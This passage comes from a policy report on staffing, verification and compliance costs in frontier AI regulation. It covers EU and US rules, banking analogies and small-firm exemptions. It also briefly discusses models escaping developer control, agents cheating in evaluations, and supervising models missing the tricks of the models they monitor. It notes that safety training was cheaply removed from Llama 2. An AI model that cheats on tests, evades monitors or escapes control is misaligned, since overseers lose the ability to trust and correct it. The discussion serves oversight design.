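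Fully evaluating 20 new models a year would take about 36 evaluators, and evaluating 80 would take about 145. The estimate leaves out building new tests when old ones become too easy, and investigating incidents. At two staff-weeks each, investigating the 80 or more losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI would take at least another 160 staff-weeks, as long as reading the evidence for all 40 models.

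The present team is therefore large enough to do more than collect documents, but only if it chooses carefully how to spend its time. It could spend 400 staff-weeks fully evaluating the five most capable models, 140 reading the evidence for the other 35, and the remaining 340 on surprise tests and incidents. The more serious shortage may be of people who can design a good test of loss of control, since twenty ordinary evaluators can't make up for the lack of one such person.

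### Private verifiers

Legislators could have private companies do most of the testing, as the FRONTIER Act would with its licensed verifiers. This adds capacity only if enough qualified people exist outside government, and Christoph warns that there are even fewer independent evaluators who can assess frontier models than there are staff at the AI Office. A sudden legal demand for verifiers might just draw testers away from public institutes.

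Regulators also need to check the verifiers. Charlie Bullock warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to be lenient, but a licence helps only if the regulator checks enough work to catch a lenient verifier. If verifiers carried out all 160 risk-area evaluations in the example and the regulator repeated a random tenth of them in full, it would need about seven evaluators instead of 73. If one verifier passed five dangerous results in a year, the regulator would have about a 41% chance of rechecking at least one of them. The penalty would have to be severe, such as losing the licence, because the verifier would more often than not go undetected that year.

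It would be better still if developers couldn't choose their verifiers. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

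An AI regulator could copy all three changes. But while a second auditor can fairly easily remeasure the smoke from a factory chimney, two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control. Random assignment would make verifiers more honest, but it wouldn't settle such disagreements. Private verification therefore works best as a substitute for public staff where a second team can repeat the test and expect a similar result.

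### Fees, pay and AI assistance

Fees on AI developers would pay for more public staff without using tax money. Fifty more people at €200,000 each, including overheads, would cost €10 million a year, or €1 million per developer if ten developers shared it. By comparison, the chips alone for a 10^27 FLOP training run cost about $350 million at the prices Heim and Koessler's figures imply. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for supervision, but it limits the fee to 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. An AI developer that was losing money would pay nothing under such a limit, so it would be better to base the fee on AI spending.

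Fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises, especially if those companies can switch to another regulator. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and came under the supervision of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was close to failure within months, and Congress later abolished the agency. Developers can't choose a different AI Office within the EU, so this danger is smaller there than it would be with competing private verifiers.

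Filling the posts will take changes to hiring as well as more money. Transformer reports that the AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must also be EU citizens and may wait months for an answer, by which time some have taken other jobs. Britain's institute pays more than the ordinary civil service and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Raising the pay of 40 specialists from $100,000 to $200,000 would cost only $4 million a year, and the EU could drop the citizenship rule for at least some of the posts. But some of the new staff would come from other public bodies, as at least two people had already left the AI Office for the British institute.

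AI could do much of the reading. If an evaluation produces 10,000 transcripts of agents at work and each takes ten minutes to read, one person would need about 42 working weeks to read them all. If a model picked out the 300 most suspicious, reading those would take about 50 hours. Officials could test the model by adding transcripts in which they had hidden signs of cheating and counting how many of those it picked out.

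Using AI models to supervise other models would greatly increase regulators' capacity for routine work, but officials would then have to check the supervising models. A supervising model might miss the same tricks as the model it supervises, particularly if one company trained both. Officials should therefore use models from several developers, run them on their own computers and read a random sample of the transcripts that no model found suspicious. A hidden test covers only the kinds of cheating that officials thought of, so a high score wouldn't rule out cleverer kinds.

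According to Martino Lena, Hungary has suggested another remedy, which is to put EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Inspectors would see decisions as developers made them instead of reconstructing them from documents. However, placing four people at each of five companies would take half of the present AI safety unit, and inspectors who work in a company every day may come to share its views.

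### What a simple rule still requires

A compute rule needs far fewer people, as long as developers report honestly. If checking each compute report against chip purchases and cloud records took a week, one official could check 40 reports a year. Finding an unreported training run takes different skills, including tracing chips and searching for data centres. Under a low cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose, intelligence agencies in several countries would have to do this work.

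Regulators also need people who understand the accounting behind banking's simple ratio. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers used an accounting treatment known as Repo 105 to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet temporarily at the end of a quarter. It therefore reported less borrowing than it usually had, and a ratio calculated correctly from its reported figures would have been misleading. American officials were working inside the bank at the time, but Lehman hadn't told them about the practice.

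Regulators must also act when a company breaks the rule. A bank whose capital falls too low faces automatic limits on dividends, but nothing automatically stops a training run that passes a compute cap. An official has to establish the facts, order the developer to stop and defend the order in court, perhaps against a company whose lawyers outnumber the regulator's staff. A run may finish within months, so an agency that needs a year to prepare its case can only punish the breach afterwards. A threshold that triggers extra duties is easier to enforce, because officials can still impose those duties after the model is finished.

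Legislators can make a shortage of staff less dangerous by deciding what developers may do while a check is pending. At present, an EU provider can release a model before the AI Office has read its report, so unchecked models can reach the public when the office is short of staff. The law could instead set fixed limits on the release of the largest models, such as access only for vetted customers, until officials or a verifier they had assigned had checked the evaluation. Developers would then wait longer for full release when staff were short, but unchecked models would not reach the general public.

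American drug regulation works roughly this way, because a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. By 1992 the delays were so long that drug companies agreed to pay fees for more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. In return, the agency accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later found that drugs it approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems. An AI regulator could accept the fees but keep the limits on release in force whenever it missed a deadline, so its staff would have no reason to approve a model they hadn't finished checking.

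## Compliance costs and exemptions for smaller developers

Detailed rules need staff at the developer as well as at the regulator. Somebody has to write the safety framework, run the tests, answer the auditor's questions and keep the records. A company with one covered model has to do nearly all of this whether it employs 50 people or 5,000. Economists call this a fixed cost, because it stays about the same however large the business is. It weighs most on small firms, which have less money to spread it over:

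**Burden = fixed yearly cost ÷ yearly budget**

Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year, enough for ten specialists at $400,000 each and $1 million of outside auditing. That is 10% of a $50 million budget, 0.5% of a $1 billion budget and 0.05% of a $10 billion one. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, which spends about $333 million a year on AI, would pay 1.5% of that spending.

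Some compliance costs grow with the business. Monitoring costs more when there are more conversations, and a company that releases ten models has more to test than one that releases a single model. If the first model cost $5 million and each extra model added $1 million, a laboratory with ten models and a $10 billion budget would pay $14 million, or 0.14% of its budget. A firm with one model and a $50 million budget would pay 10%, about 70 times the larger laboratory's share.

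### What the published estimates count

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act. In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that the Act would add 6–10% to investment in developing a high-risk AI system, including the cost of proving compliance, and called this a theoretical maximum. A study that the Commission had ordered before drafting the law put the cost at up to 17% of development costs.

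High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, and both estimates date from before the Act had any duties for general-purpose models. The 17% therefore measures the cost of regulating products such as recruitment tools, not frontier models. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, says in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) that official assessments put compliance for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. That figure doesn't measure the cost of frontier rules either.

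*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, a paper from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, examines an official estimate for a California rule that makes businesses assess the risks of processing personal information. Officials multiplied a cost per business by three guesses at the number of businesses to get first-year totals of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. They expected later years to cost 15–30% as much. These totals cover a very large number of ordinary companies, and they don't show what SB 53 costs a frontier developer.

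Cost estimates for the frontier duties themselves are harder to find. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring developers to make a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. It judges that these developers could absorb the cost because only a handful of well-resourced companies build frontier AI, though it doesn't assume that this will last. The judgment is based on the companies' resources rather than an estimate of the cost.

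A rough calculation suggests that testing may not be the largest compliance cost. If a full evaluation of one risk area takes 20 staff-weeks, as assumed earlier, the four areas in the EU's Code of Practice take 80, or a little under two people working for a year. At $400,000 per person per year, that is about $730,000 per model. Security is much harder to price, because keeping out an amateur thief is cheap but keeping out a foreign intelligence service could cost far more than $5 million a year.

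### A simpler rule for small banks

Legislators can reduce compliance costs for small firms by exempting them or by offering them a simpler rule. American bank regulators have offered small banks a simpler rule, the community bank leverage ratio, since 2020.

A bank may choose this option if it has less than $10 billion in assets and a fairly simple business. Its off-balance-sheet exposures can't exceed 25% of its assets, and its trading positions can't exceed 5%. Its leverage ratio must also stay above a set level, which regulators cut from 9% to 8% on 1 July 2026. The bank then doesn't have to calculate or report risk-weighted ratios, and the law treats it as having met those requirements.

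The simple rule is also stricter. A bank with assets of 100 and an average risk weight of 60% needs total capital of 6 (10% of its risk-weighted assets) to count as "well capitalized" under the ordinary rules, and at least 5 of that must be tier 1, the higher-quality kind. Under the simple rule it needs more than 8, all of it tier 1. The ordinary rules also require tier 1 capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, but this exceeds 8 only if the average risk weight is above 100%, which is rare. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, only five of the 1,768 eligible banking organisations not using the simple rule would face a lower tier 1 requirement under it.

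In June 2025, 1,658 of the 3,426 eligible banking organisations, or 48%, had opted in to this arrangement. Take-up was 57% among those with less than $500 million in assets but only 28% among those with more than $1 billion, which is consistent with fixed compliance costs weighing more heavily on smaller banks. Take-up was also higher among banks that already had more capital. Of the individual banks that met the size and simplicity tests, 31% of those with a leverage ratio between 9% and 10% took part, compared with 57% of those above 12%.

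A bank close to the limit has good reason to hesitate before joining the scheme, because one bad year could push it out and force it to rebuild the calculations it had abandoned. Some participants kept both systems running for that reason, and so lost much of the scheme's benefit. Regulators have therefore given a bank that stops qualifying four quarters to recover, up from two, provided its ratio stays above 7%. It can't use this grace period for more than eight quarters in five years.

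The savings may also be smaller than advertised. In 2020 the agencies estimated that the average time to prepare a bank's quarterly report would fall by about three and a half hours, mostly because of the new option, which they assumed 60% of banks would adopt. Reporting is only one part of the cost, but many banks evidently decided that the savings were not worth the extra capital.

The cut in the community bank leverage ratio requirement to 8% makes another 477 organisations eligible. Federal Reserve staff estimated in *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026) that the cut would let existing participants expand their balance sheets by about $64 billion and slightly increase the risk that some of them fail. They thought the relief was worth that risk.

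An AI version might let a small developer above the compute threshold skip the safety framework and the audit if it accepted strict fixed limits. It would have to offer its model only through its own servers, serve only customers whose identity it had checked, and never publish the model's files. The developer would lose sales but avoid the expense of compliance staff.

An AI scheme could usefully copy two features of the bank scheme. First, a bank can't qualify just by being small, so an AI scheme could exclude a small developer that trains its model heavily on hacking exercises. Second, a bank that declines the simple rule must still follow the detailed one. A start-up that wanted to publish its model files could refuse the fixed limits, but would then have to do the full evaluation. However, limits on release don't protect against a model that escapes during testing.

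### EU relief for smaller firms

The EU has widened its relief for small firms, though mostly not for frontier developers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. The Act already made some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and at most €50 million in turnover or €43 million in total assets. The Omnibus extends several of these allowances to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in total assets, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

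Smaller developers get simplified documentation, quality-management duties scaled to their size and priority access to sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision. Their maximum fine for most breaches is now the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, while larger companies face the higher of the two.

None of this changes the substantive duties for general-purpose models. The Omnibus leaves those articles as they were, along with the separate article on fines for the companies that provide such models. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the difference looks like this:

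| | If it sells a high-risk hiring tool | If it sells a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Simplified form | No new relief |
| Internal quality or risk management | In proportion to its size | No new relief |
| Usual maximum fine | €3 million (3% of turnover) | €15 million |

ACT complains that its members got no "breathing room" on general-purpose models. The complaint is reasonable for routine paperwork, such as describing a modest model's training data. The Act's explanatory text says that small providers should have simplified ways to comply, but the articles containing the duties don't include any. The complaint is much weaker for the most capable models. A model that can help someone build a weapon is no safer because its developer has 200 employees, so the EU was right not to tie those duties to headcount. A lower maximum fine would have been harmless,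 since €15 million could ruin a small company and regulators rarely need to threaten a fine that large.

### Firms that modify another developer's model

Many small companies adapt an existing large model instead of training one, and the EU spares nearly all of them the duties of a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

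For a model trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is therefore 10^27, which no small firm will reach. The law firm Freshfields explains that a company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other. A company that can't estimate this model's compute therefore faces a threshold 300 times lower than one that can, which gives companies a strong reason to produce an estimate.

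The one-third rule is a poor guide to danger, though it suits a company that teaches a model to answer questions about tax. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models, which anyone could download. Doing the same to a frontier model would take far less than a third of its original compute. Regulating every hobbyist as a provider wouldn't help much, because a person who removes safeguards to build a weapon won't file a report. It would be better to require the original developer to test, before publishing a model, how dangerous it becomes once someone has removed the safeguards.

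### What firms do near a cut-off

If an exemption ends at a fixed size, a growing firm can keep its advantage by staying just below that size, splitting into smaller firms, or selling itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department.

Banks have for years limited their growth to stay below regulatory thresholds. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and heavier ones above $50 billion. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson found that banks just below those thresholds grew more slowly after the Act. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under $50 billion for several years, partly by selling loans. In 2015 it tried to grow well past $50 billion by buying another bank, so that the new costs would be spread over a much larger business, but the deal collapsed.

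In 2018, Congress raised the $50 billion asset threshold for stricter bank regulation. New York Community Bancorp later grew past $100 billion through two acquisitions. In January 2024 it cut its dividend by about 70%, partly because of large losses on property loans and partly to build up capital for the rules that apply at that size. The episode shows how abruptly a size threshold can increase a company's obligations.

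European legislators have the same worry. In February 2026, committees of the European Parliament backed relief for mid-sized companies under a separate set of laws. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* (2026) says the relief is meant to avoid "cliff-edge situations", in which a company's duties jump as it outgrows the small-firm category. But extending relief to larger firms mostly moves the jump to a higher threshold. Under the AI Omnibus, a company can hire its 250th employee without losing the concessions, but it may hesitate to hire its 750th because it would then lose them.

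A study of AI developers like the one on banks would need several years of data on companies near a line, and SB 53 has been in force for less than one. The incentives are easier to work out:

**Extra sales needed to pay for compliance = yearly compliance cost ÷ profit margin on those sales**

If full duties cost $5 million and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $25 million in sales to cover them. Under a $500 million revenue threshold, a company with sales of $510 million would therefore be better off at $499 million. A bank growing 5% a year would take a year to get from $500 million to $525 million. An AI company whose revenue doubles every year would do so in less than a month, and would have little reason to slow its growth to save $5 million. Companies staying small to avoid the rules are therefore probably less of a problem for AI revenue thresholds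 than for banking thresholds, at least while the AI industry grows this fast.

Splitting up is difficult too, since the main American laws count affiliated companies together. Selling to a large laboratory is more plausible, because the laboratory can add the start-up's model to a compliance system it already runs and save most of the $5 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, $5 million every year is worth $50 million today, so the start-up is worth up to $50 million more to the laboratory than to its founders. That difference might lead the founders of a $100 million company to sell, but it probably wouldn't change the decision for a company worth $5 billion.

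The cost of computing has favored large developers far more than compliance costs have. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders and many of the staff of a smaller AI developer (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively) and licensed its technology. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied at the time.

### Whether detailed rules entrench the large laboratories

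Because of the fixed-cost argument, many critics expect detailed rules to protect dominant companies. Some evidence from privacy law supports them. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. The GDPR applied to small suppliers as well as large ones.

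Supporters of compute thresholds reply that frontier rules apply to very few companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if regulators judged models by their tested abilities instead, someone would have to test every model, and only large companies could afford that. A threshold limits the expense to developers that have already paid for an enormous training run. The article accepts that some dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

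This reply is convincing for a threshold near the frontier. At the prices used earlier, the chips for a 10^27 FLOP run cost about $350 million, so $5 million of compliance adds 1.4%. A developer that can raise $350 million is unlikely to give up over another $5 million. The California Assembly's privacy committee made a similar point when it described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" law for developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

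But Transformer's case assumes that the threshold slowly rises. If it stays put, cheaper chips bring in smaller companies:

| Training run | Chip rental today | $5 million as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About $3.5 million | About 140% |
| 10^26 FLOP | About $35 million | About 14% |
| 10^27 FLOP | About $350 million | About 1.4% |

These shares overstate the burden because a developer's whole budget is larger than its chip rental. Even so, the first row gives some support to David Sacks's worry about a 10^25 threshold when the law has no second test of size, because full compliance could cost more than the training run. This would discourage companies that follow the large laboratories and sell nearly the same product for less, and the large laboratories would welcome their exit.

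Exempting the followers is also risky, because the improvements that let them train cheaply let them reach dangerous abilities cheaply too. Under a cost-benefit test like the FRONTIER Act's, a duty that costs $5 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion attack by more than one in 200,000. The developer's budget is not part of this test. It matters only for deciding who should pay, so a small developer's inability to afford the duty doesn't justify an exemption.

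The fixed-cost argument for exempting small developers is strongest for general requirements, such as a long framework, a yearly audit and a standing compliance department, and weak for a narrow duty aimed at a particular danger. One full evaluation for biological risks, at 20 staff-weeks, would cost about $180,000, or less than 0.4% of a $50 million budget. A duty to report a model that has escaped its developer's control would cost almost nothing unless a model escaped. Small developers above a low compute threshold could reasonably be given both duties and exempted from the rest. If $180,000 is too much for them, a public institute could run the evaluation, which would be good value for taxpayers because a pathogen would endanger them.
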